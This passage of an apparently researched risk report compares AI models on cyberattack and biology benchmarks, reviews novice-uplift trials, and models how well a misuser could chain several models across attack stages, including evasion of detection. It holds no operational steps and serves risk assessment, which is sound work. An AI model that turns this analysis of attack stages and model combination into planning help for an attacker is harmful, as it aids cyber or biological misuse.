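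The order of the leading companies reverses in one published result. *CyberGym* tests whether models can reproduce known bugs, which is easier than exploiting them. In June 2026, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Chance could plausibly explain the 1.8-point lead. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models are close to the highest possible score, partly because the instructions don't make it clear that a model may use only the bug it was given.

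### One leader on two stages

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares models on two stages of an attack, using the same prompts and effort limits. The web-exploitation track has 110 bugs in 15 real web applications. The post-exploitation track uses eight simulated company networks to test whether an attacker who has reached one computer can take over others.

The researchers tested six systems, each pairing a model with a coding tool that lets it run commands. They did not test Mythos Preview. The table gives the systems' success rates without hints.

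| Model | Web exploitation, average of three runs | Post-exploitation, average of three runs | Web exploitation, single attempt | Post-exploitation, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 19.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 16.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 10.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 17.1% |
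| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, led both tracks on every measure, so a composite of the best system for each track would have used only GPT-5.5. Its lead over Opus 4.7 was small on web exploitation and large on post-exploitation.

In single attempts, the models below first place appear to have different strengths. Opus 4.7 was second on web exploitation but tied for fourth on post-exploitation, where Qwen-3.7-Max was second. When Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, the models ranked in the same order on both tracks, except that DeepSeek and GLM tied on web exploitation. With only single attempts to go on, noise could have been mistaken for specialisation.

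The post-exploitation scores for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons, so they may overstate how useful the model would have been to an attacker.

Systems could still differ at smaller stages within these two broad tracks. Liu and colleagues sort the systems' actions on company networks into seven kinds, such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation (gaining more control over a computer), but they report how often each system tried each kind, not how often it succeeded. Different systems may also have found different web bugs. But GPT-5.5 found 28% of the bugs in at least one of its three runs, compared with 16% in an average run, so a second model would have to add more bugs than extra runs of GPT-5.5 do.

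*AgentCyberRange* also supports the lesson from the dispute over AISLE's tests. Systems failed at web exploitation mainly because they never reached the vulnerable part of the application. Telling them which pages had bugs raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. With the most detailed hints, the top success rate rose to 33.0% on web exploitation and 46.3% on post-exploitation. A composite built from tests with hints would therefore make attacks look much easier than they are.

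### The models of autumn 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead on the tests that allow a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. In May, no public model had reached full code execution on that test in the standard setup. The test can no longer separate the best models, and the score may be inflated because the bugs were public and the model could have seen material about them in training.

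OpenAI built a newer test to address this concern, using 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 39.0% according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so developing exploits for recent bugs is still far from solved.

According to noze, Astra scored 42.4% on *ExploitGym*, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI measured Astra's highest cyber scores without the public version's safeguards. If Fable was tested with its safeguards on, refusals may explain part of the gap.

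CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests models on whole attacks with several stages. Epoch AI gives scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, and says Irregular confirmed that results from different companies are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Mythos models were ahead of OpenAI's Sol, and OpenAI took the lead with Astra. The leader has changed more clearly with new releases than between stages of an attack.

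Models from the same company show a similar pattern. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is better than its predecessor at identifying bugs but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. According to its report on Mythos 5.1, this later model beats Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic ran. Opus 5 is weaker at some stages than at others, but there is little sign that it would outperform the Mythos models at any stage.

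These comparisons stop in September. No comparable cyber scores seem to be public yet for the leading models of November 2026, which include Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

The ranking can differ greatly for the versions ordinary customers use. On a cybersecurity benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, while the small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 67.80%. Astra did well on other cyber tests, so refusals are a more likely explanation than a lack of ability, though the scores alone can't confirm this. If so, an attacker might find a weaker model more useful at some stages because it answers requests that stronger models refuse.

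Avoiding detection is the stage where a second model could most plausibly add real capability. Irregular gave Astra short tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded 100% of the time in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting bugs, but only 52% of the time in evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If an attack needed one success in each area at these rates, Astra would succeed 52% of the time. Adding a model that succeeded at 80% of evasion tasks would raise that to 80%, even if the second model was poor at everything else.

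It is also possible that all the leading models are weak at evasion. Liu and colleagues found that the systems they tested repeatedly set off decoy machines and left warnings in security logs, although some could get around antivirus software. Irregular compared Astra only with another OpenAI model, so its results can't show whether another company's model is better at evasion.

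## What do biological studies show about people using several models?

Two trials published in February 2026 let people with little biology experience freely use several AI models. The models helped a lot with tasks on a computer, but they did not clearly help people finish a series of tasks in a laboratory. Neither trial included a group limited to one model, so neither can show how much people gained from having several.

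### How biology differs from hacking

An attacker can carry out almost every stage of a cyberattack on a computer, so a model can in principle do the work itself. A biological attack also requires people to obtain materials and handle them. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages. The table lists the main barrier at each stage and the state of tests of what AI models can do there.

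| Stage | Main barrier | Tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Leading models are near the top score |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | OpenAI has tests but has not published the method |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | Several, with room for models to improve |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | No agreed test |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | No agreed test |
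| Evasion | Institutional | No agreed test |

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If someone fails because they lack this skill, switching to a model that knows more biology may improve their plan without helping them at the bottleneck stage.

Combining models also adds little at ideation, because the leading models already score near the maximum on the usual test. Enhancement depends partly on information, and models do not yet score near the maximum on its tests, so one model can still do clearly better than another.

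The pool also includes specialised biological models, which predict or design proteins and genetic sequences. According to Anterola and colleagues, these models mainly affect enhancement. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of 57 leading tools that the same analysis examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

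### Why there is no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common danger threshold for biology, as they had for cyberattacks, but concluded that there is too little evidence to set a number. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so analysts have no record to check their estimates against. They can check estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and simulated networks.

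The available tests don't fill the gap. A good test would leave room for models to improve, be accepted by several companies and cover the whole chain, but Anterola and colleagues found none that does all three. Anthropic's uplift trials, which compare the plans people write with and without Claude, come closest, but outsiders can't replicate them.

The paper therefore describes a threshold that somebody could set later. A model would cross it by raising the chance of a successful attack by a factor fixed in advance, such as two, with the improvement mostly in the acquisition, formulation and delivery stages. Experts would have to estimate AI's effect at each stage, and nobody has yet published such estimates for the whole chain. Without them, analysts can't calculate the composite frontier for biology, the single-model frontier, or the lead time between them.

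### Does the leading model change from task to task?

Published scores are too incomplete to answer this question. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems in laboratory work, is the only test Anterola and colleagues compile that has numerical scores for models from more than one developer.

| Model | Released | Approximate VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 30% |
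| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |

The top score has mostly risen with new releases, as in cybersecurity, but gaps of a few points mean little. Chan and colleagues give 43.8% for the leading model in the original VCT study, which came out months before GPT-5, so the scores probably depend on the version of the test or the setup. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The table stops in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the leading models of November.

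For most other tests, only one company has published results. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of human participants at one kind of biological design, but there is no matching figure for an OpenAI or Google model. We can't compare the companies' models by their safety classifications either, because each company uses its own threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have also, as a precaution, treated some models as past their lower biological thresholds without firm proof that the models had crossed them.

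One result is weak evidence that models can rank differently on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the VCT, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful in its uplift trials. People's plans had scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The reversal between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could easily be noise. Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

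### Novices with several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report the larger study of work on a computer. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The 57 participants were all novices in biology and formed two cohorts:

- Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between working with AI models and working without them.
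- Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. The researchers assigned each person to work either with models or without, and most did one task.

The eight sets of tasks covered virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and other areas of biological research. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

Participants in the model group could freely use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Once an hour they could also ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report. The control group had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off.

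The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio slightly overstates the gain in accuracy, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%, more than three times as high.

Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for controls and 22.2% for experts without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for controls and 31.0% for experts. The novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, but they had more time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and novices had up to 90 on the VCT and the human pathogen test.

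The exception was a long virology task. Controls scored 58.2% on it and novices with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it.

### Why did models often do better alone?

In this study, models working alone often did better than novices who could use several models, so a model's own score does not reliably predict what a novice will achieve with it.

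| Set of tasks | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, novices could have nearly doubled their score by handing in a model's answers unchanged.

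The result was reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, but the conditions favoured people. Participants had up to four hours and could search the web, while each model answered from a single prompt. A few participants also found exam questions published in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

The gap was also wide on ABC-Bench, a set of three coding tasks. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in the benchmark's own study beat the median expert on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models did very well on one task and scored zero on another.

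If participants had used each model where it was strongest, they should have at least matched the best single model. On most sets with comparable scores, they fell short of it, so they were even further below the composite frontier.

The likeliest explanation is that novices can't tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that they often made things worse by overruling them. In the researchers' coding of participants' comments, 83.1% had tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9% had expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. (The paper calls these shares of participants, but they match fractions of 77, not 57, so they may count a person once for each set of tasks.)

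A second model doesn't solve this problem, because a novice lacks the knowledge to decide which model is right when the two disagree. One participant reported getting contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and having to do outside research to find out which was right.

### How did participants divide the work?

Gemini 2.5 Pro received 33.5% of all messages, more than any other model. Participants used Deep Research in 37.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 arrived halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Zhang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the results, but with so few users the study could have missed an effect.

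These totals can't show whether people matched models to tasks, because someone who sent Gemini only the questions it was best at could produce the same share of messages as someone who used it out of habit. Participants most often used models for research (93.5%) and for direct answers to key questions (80.5%). About half were unsure how to compare models' answers, which suggests that many put the same question to more than one model. That is closer to getting a second opinion than to giving each model a different stage, as the composite assumes people do.

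The larger problem is that the study compares people using several models with people using none, and has no group using just one. One good model might have raised accuracy from 5% to 17% by itself, or it might have raised it only to 12%, with the rest of the gain coming from having more models. The results fit both possibilities equally well. Most earlier studies gave people just one model, but they used different people and tasks, so comparing their results with this study's doesn't isolate the gain from combining models either.

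### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar help carries over to physical work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked without human guidance.

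The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, switch between models, or run several at once. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

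The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did no better on this measure, but there were too few successes to rule out an improvement. The confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

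Results were better for cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result is not strong evidence. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

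The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as without, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, though use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Extra use could still help, because the estimate is imprecise and people who are struggling may use the models more.

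OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. As in the other study, these group totals don't show which model people used for which task. This trial also had no group limited to a single model.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. If all chatbots share this weakness, switching between them won't fix it.

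### Was the problem skill or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the trial's result was due partly to wrong advice from the models, not only to participants' lack of hands-on skill. SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task, which includes a planning step that needs only a computer.

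Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choice. The notebooks show that only 29 then used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. The trial's main result would have risen by less, because people also had to complete two other tasks.

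In this task, then, people were held back partly by a step that depended on information, and a better model could have helped. But these people already had models from three companies, and about half of those who requested materials still went wrong. The counts don't show whether any available model would have given the right advice, or if people failed to get it or didn't recognise it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence. They maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience contributed to the article. The cell culture results partly support this view, since more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected. However, few novices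 completed all three core tasks, which counts against it.

If Jia and colleagues are right, fewer people would fail at the physical stages, so differences between models at the information stages would matter more. Forecasters seem to think other barriers would remain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold benefit from models, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

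### Would newer models help more?

Both trials used models from 2025, which are now far behind the frontier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the laboratory trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have completed one yet.

In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues concluded that AI mainly improves performance on digital tasks and has much less effect on physical ones. The review relies heavily on the same two trials, so it adds little independent support.

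### A trial that would settle the matter

To measure the gain from combining models, researchers would need to assign novices at random to four groups, all working on harmless stand-ins for the stages of interest:

| Group | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Internet only | What people can do without AI |
| Internet and one model | The benefit of a single good model |
| Internet and several models, used at will | What people gain in practice from having a choice |
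| Internet and several models, with one assigned to each stage | What people could gain if somebody else made the choice |

Both February trials lack the comparison between the second and third groups. If the fourth group beat the second but the third did not, the models would have different strengths that novices can't exploit without help. If neither beat the second, the composite's advantage would have no practical benefit, at least for novices doing those tasks.

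For a fair test, the researchers would have to choose the models using a separate set of tasks and give every group that uses models the same time and number of messages. Running each model alone on the same tasks, with the same tools, would show how much of its ability people fail to use.

Such a trial is practical for work on a computer. Suppose people with one model answer 17% of questions correctly and people with several answer 24% correctly, a seven-point gain like the one Lee found when choosing models by type of task. Each group would need to answer about 520 questions for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if some people are much better than others.

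A laboratory version would be much harder to run. If 5% of people with one model completed the core tasks and having several models doubled that to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect the difference. Active Site had 77 in its model group. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by measuring intermediate steps, where successes are common enough to compare.

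## What does a real misuser lose when moving work between models?

Moving unfinished work from one AI model to another usually loses something, and the loss can cancel the benefit of switching. In coding tests from 2026, strong models that took over a weaker model's work with its full history closed less than half of the gap between the two. But two equally good models from different companies have done better taking turns than either did alone. Malicious actors use several models, though no published case shows a combination achieving what no single model could.

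A misuser has to learn which model is best at each stage, divide the task, carry context from one model to the next, adapt prompts and tools, check intermediate results, and get access to the models. Some of these steps mainly take time or money, while others make the whole attempt less likely to succeed.

### How reliable do handoffs have to be?

Suppose each handoff multiplies the chance of success by a fraction *h*. In the earlier example with three models and three stages, using every model at its best stage takes two handoffs, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × *h*², or 0.729*h*². Using two models takes only one handoff, but the success rate at one stage falls to 0.6, so the overall chance is 0.486*h*. A single model needs no handoffs and has a 0.27 chance of success.

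One model is therefore best if *h* is below 0.56, two are best from 0.56 to 0.67, and three are best above 0.67. As before, only the three-model plan can reach the 50% threshold, and it needs an *h* of at least 0.83 to do so.

The table also gives the lead time, assuming as before that every model's log-odds rise by 1 a year at every stage, and that *h* stays the same.

| *h* | Best plan today | Chance of success today | Lead time at the 50% threshold |
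|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three models | 73% | about 20 months |
| 0.9 | Three models | 59% | about 15 months |
| 0.8 | Three models | 47% | about 6 months |
| 0.7 | Three models | 36% | none |
| 0.6 | Two models | 29% | none |
| 0.5 | One model | 27% | none |

If each handoff has a 70% chance of succeeding (*h* = 0.7), the combination is clearly better than any single model today but has no lead time. Two handoffs cap its chance of success at 49%, however good the models become, and the best single model reaches 50% before any two-model plan does. The lead time disappears once *h* falls to about 0.72. The lead time would last longer if handoffs became more reliable as the models improved.

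In the milder example, using one model is best unless *h* is above 0.875. Using three is best only when *h* is above 0.94, and reaching 50% requires an *h* of 0.99.

### Finding the best plan when switching is costly

An analyst can compare every possible plan for three models and three stages, since there are only 27. With five models and nine stages there are almost two million, but a stage-by-stage calculation finds the best one quickly. Let *V*(*m*, *k*) be the highest chance of completing stages 1 to *k* if model *m* does stage *k*. For the first stage, *V*(*m*, 1) = *p*(*m*, 1). For each later stage:

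*V*(*m*, *k*) = *p*(*m*, *k*) × max[ *V*(*m*, *k* − 1), *h* × max *V*(*m*′, *k* − 1) ]

Here *m*′ ranges over all the other models. The first term in the square brackets keeps the same model, and the second takes over from another model and pays for the handoff. The highest value at the last stage is the chance of success under the best plan. With an *h* of 0.8, the example gives:

| Model doing the latest stage | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
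|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Model B reaches 0.65 at stage 2 by taking over from Model A, because 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.60 that B achieves at stage 1 alone. Using A, then B, then C gives the final 0.47.

The calculation also works if *h* differs between pairs of models, but it assumes that the loss from a handoff depends only on the two models involved. If errors and confusion built up over several handoffs, the calculation would underestimate the total loss.

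### Choosing models and dividing the task

People seem to have trouble picking the best model for a task, as automatic routers do. Engine Labs, which sells a coding agent, says in *Alloyed agents* that its users learn which models suit which tasks mostly by trial and error, and that predicting the best model for each step is probably impossible. A misuser might need to try the models on similar work even to choose one for a whole stage.

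Knowing which model is best may not be enough if the models have to agree among themselves. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) studied teams of different leading models that discussed problems freely, with no assigned roles. The teams consistently failed to use their most expert member's knowledge, even when the researchers told them which member it was. A person who assigns each stage to one model avoids this problem but has to choose the right model for each stage.

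Dividing a task also takes effort away from doing it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of agents on six benchmarks, each with the same total amount of reasoning. Coordination overhead, set at zero for a single agent, ranged from 58% to 515% across the kinds of team. One kind needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. This overhead comes from splitting up the work, so it would arise even if every agent ran the same model.

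*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of models in a game with three roles. It compared each team's scores with the average its three members achieved when each played with two copies of itself. Coordination scores were lower for all six mixed teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while scores on basic tasks were mostly higher. Overall, five teams scored within 0.8 points of the average for their members. That is a poor result for mixing, because the comparison was with the average member, not the best one. Changing which model played which role also changed one team's score, so a good set of models can do worse if the work is divided badly.

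### Carrying the work across

A second model may receive the first model's files without the reasons for the choices in them. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines its title term as the extra effort a coding agent spends because a handoff left out something it needed. The agent may repeat tests, reread files, break something that worked, or misinterpret the purpose of the earlier work.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how switching models partway through each attempt affected the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. It paired Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 with the much stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points.

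| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Stronger model takes over with the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model takes over with the weaker one's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Stronger model takes over with only the edited files | 72.4% | 79.7% |

With the full history, the stronger model recovered 47% of the gap in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. It did better when it saw only the edited files, so reading the weaker model's reasoning seems to cause much of the loss. In the Claude pair, continuing with the full history cost $1.61 per problem, while starting again with Opus cost $0.90.

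We can estimate *h* roughly by dividing the stronger model's success rate after a handoff by its success rate alone. This gives 0.87 and 0.81 with the full history, and 0.91 and 0.95 with only the files. The three-model example needs 0.83, so whether the composite reaches its threshold could depend on the form of the handoff. None of these values would be enough in the milder example.

These estimates are probably too low for a composite, though, because the weaker model went first and may have left bad code behind, whereas a composite uses the best model for each stage. Ganz and colleagues also tested handoffs from the stronger model to the weaker one. With the full history, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger one's advantage in the Claude pair and 79% in the GPT pair. With only the files, it kept 28% and 53%. Passing on the earlier model's reasoning therefore helps if that model was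 good at the task but can do harm if it was poor, and a novice may not be able to tell which it was.

The loss also depends on the task. When the GPT pair searched the web for answers, the stronger model recovered 96% of the gap after taking over. When the user revealed requirements gradually, the stronger Claude model recovered 86%. In both experiments, useful information arrived after the start, so early mistakes may have mattered less. The two models in each pair came from the same developer, and each coding problem was run only once per setup.

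The best evidence on switches between companies comes from *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models from several developers. In each pair, one model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and the other finished it. On an instruction-following test, the switch changed the second model's success rate by between about −8 and +13 percentage points. A quarter of the effects were statistically significant, many more than chance would produce.

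The largest gain came when the small GPT-5-nano finished a conversation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started. That gain is relative to GPT-5-nano working alone, so it doesn't mean that the pair beat Sonnet. Sonnet scored slightly lower after each of the eight other models' opening turns, although none of the differences was significant. A composite depends on a strong model keeping its strength when it continues another's work, and here the average loss was small. But a whole stage of an attack would depend on much more inherited work than one final reply does.

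*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could continue work that GPT-5 had begun. The 739 tasks checked, for example, whether a model respected a customer's earlier choices and avoided repeating a finished operation.

| What the second model received | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
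| The most recent part of the history | 78% to 90% | 28% to 45% |
| Structured notes of the same length | 79% to 93% | 37% to 52% |
| The full history | 89% to 95% | 42% to 58% |

Even with the full history, the models missed at least one requirement in roughly half the tasks. A single missed detail could ruin a later stage, so the last column may matter more to a misuser than the average does. These figures aren't estimates of *h*, since a model might also miss requirements when continuing its own work.

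Li and colleagues found that more history helped, while Ganz and colleagues found that a strong model did better without it. The results differ largely because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that depended on earlier decisions, whereas in the coding tests the original problem and the files already contained most of what the second model needed.

The best model for taking over also varied. GPT-5.4 was best at continuing the work, though this may be partly because the researchers used it to write and screen the tasks. In a separate set of 300 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 was best at using structured notes to find the relevant code.

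### When taking turns helps

XBOW, a company whose AI tests websites for security flaws, gives the clearest example of a gain from mixing models on security work. Its *Agents Built From Alloys* describes an agent that works in one continuous conversation, with a program choosing at random which of two models makes the next move. Each model receives all the earlier moves as if they were its own, with no mention of the other model. The company compared pairs of runs, counting a challenge as solved if either run succeeded.

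| Two runs | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in both | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 in both | 57.5% |
| One run of each model | 57.2% |
| Both models taking turns, in both runs | 68.8% |

Every row has the same number of runs, so extra attempts can't explain the gain of 11 percentage points. Running the two models separately added nothing. XBOW's explanation is that some challenges require several good ideas, and each model tends to find only some of them.

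The gain from alternating between models depended on how different they were. Among the models XBOW tried, Gemini and Sonnet had the least similar patterns of success, and alternating between them produced the largest gain. Two versions of Claude together only matched the average of their separate results. Pairing a model with a much weaker one could lower the result.

XBOW's results warrant caution because it used its own challenges, reports no margins of error, and highlights the best of several pairs, which introduces selection bias. The models date from the first half of 2025. Each challenge also covered only one part of an attack, and the agent knew where to look and what kind of flaw to find.

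A test on ordinary software problems showed a similar pattern. SWE-bench (2025) reports that switching at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39 of 50 problems, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 33 for Sonnet 4 alone. Strictly alternating between the two solved 66.6% of the full set of 500, again more than either model alone. The other combinations gave no such gain. For instance, GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 50, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 29 for Gemini alone.

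Ganz and colleagues used the same test and the same simple agent program, so their opposite result probably comes mainly from their choice of models. The models in each of their pairs came from the same developer and scored 18.5 or 25 points apart, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 came from different developers and scored almost the same.

These successes also show that a handoff doesn't always reduce the chance of success by a fixed proportion. If every change of model preserved only 95% of that chance, 20 changes would leave 36% of it, and the alternating agents could hardly have beaten either model alone. When two similar models share one complete conversation, either *h* must be close to 1 or the benefits of variety must outweigh the losses.

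Unlike a composite, alternating agents don't require anyone to find out which model leads at each stage. But at a stage that only one model can do, they would waste much of that model's advantage.

### Who checks the intermediate results?

Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the usual reference on why teams of AI agents fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agents' work from seven systems into 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 200 records in which poor specification of the task or roles accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9%, and inadequate checking for 21.3%.

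These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a handoff fails. They also don't isolate the effect of changing models, since teams made of copies of one model can fail in all three ways. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone won't remove all of these failures, because a team also needs good organisation.

In most of the systems behind MAST, agents shared a workspace. A misuser who moves between companies' products may not have one, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private context. These teams avoid some problems, such as one agent erasing the shared history, but others become more serious, such as a task's scope changing as one agent passes it to another. An agent may also delegate part of the work and then fail to use the result.

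Unchecked errors are especially damaging in a chain because later stages build on them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents forecasting an event. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the system produced a confident probability anyway.

Whether using a variety of models helps at all also seems to depend on checking. Earlier results conflicted. A 2024 method called Mixture-of-Agents, which merges answers from different companies' models, beat every individual model, but a 2025 version that used copies of one good model did better still. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, a mixed team did far better than a team of identical models when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage when the models took a majority vote. A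 mixed team is more likely to produce at least one right answer, which is useful only if there is a way to recognise it.

Two other studies found that mixing models helps even without a stage-by-stage plan. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixed team of eight agents scored up to 14.3 percentage points higher than eight agents all running the best single model. That is the largest gain on one test of formal logic, so it probably overstates the usual benefit. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a debating team is equivalent to. On three tests, the limit was 1.2 to 1.7 independent agents for teams of identical models and 1.8 to 2.9 for mixed teams, however many agents joined.

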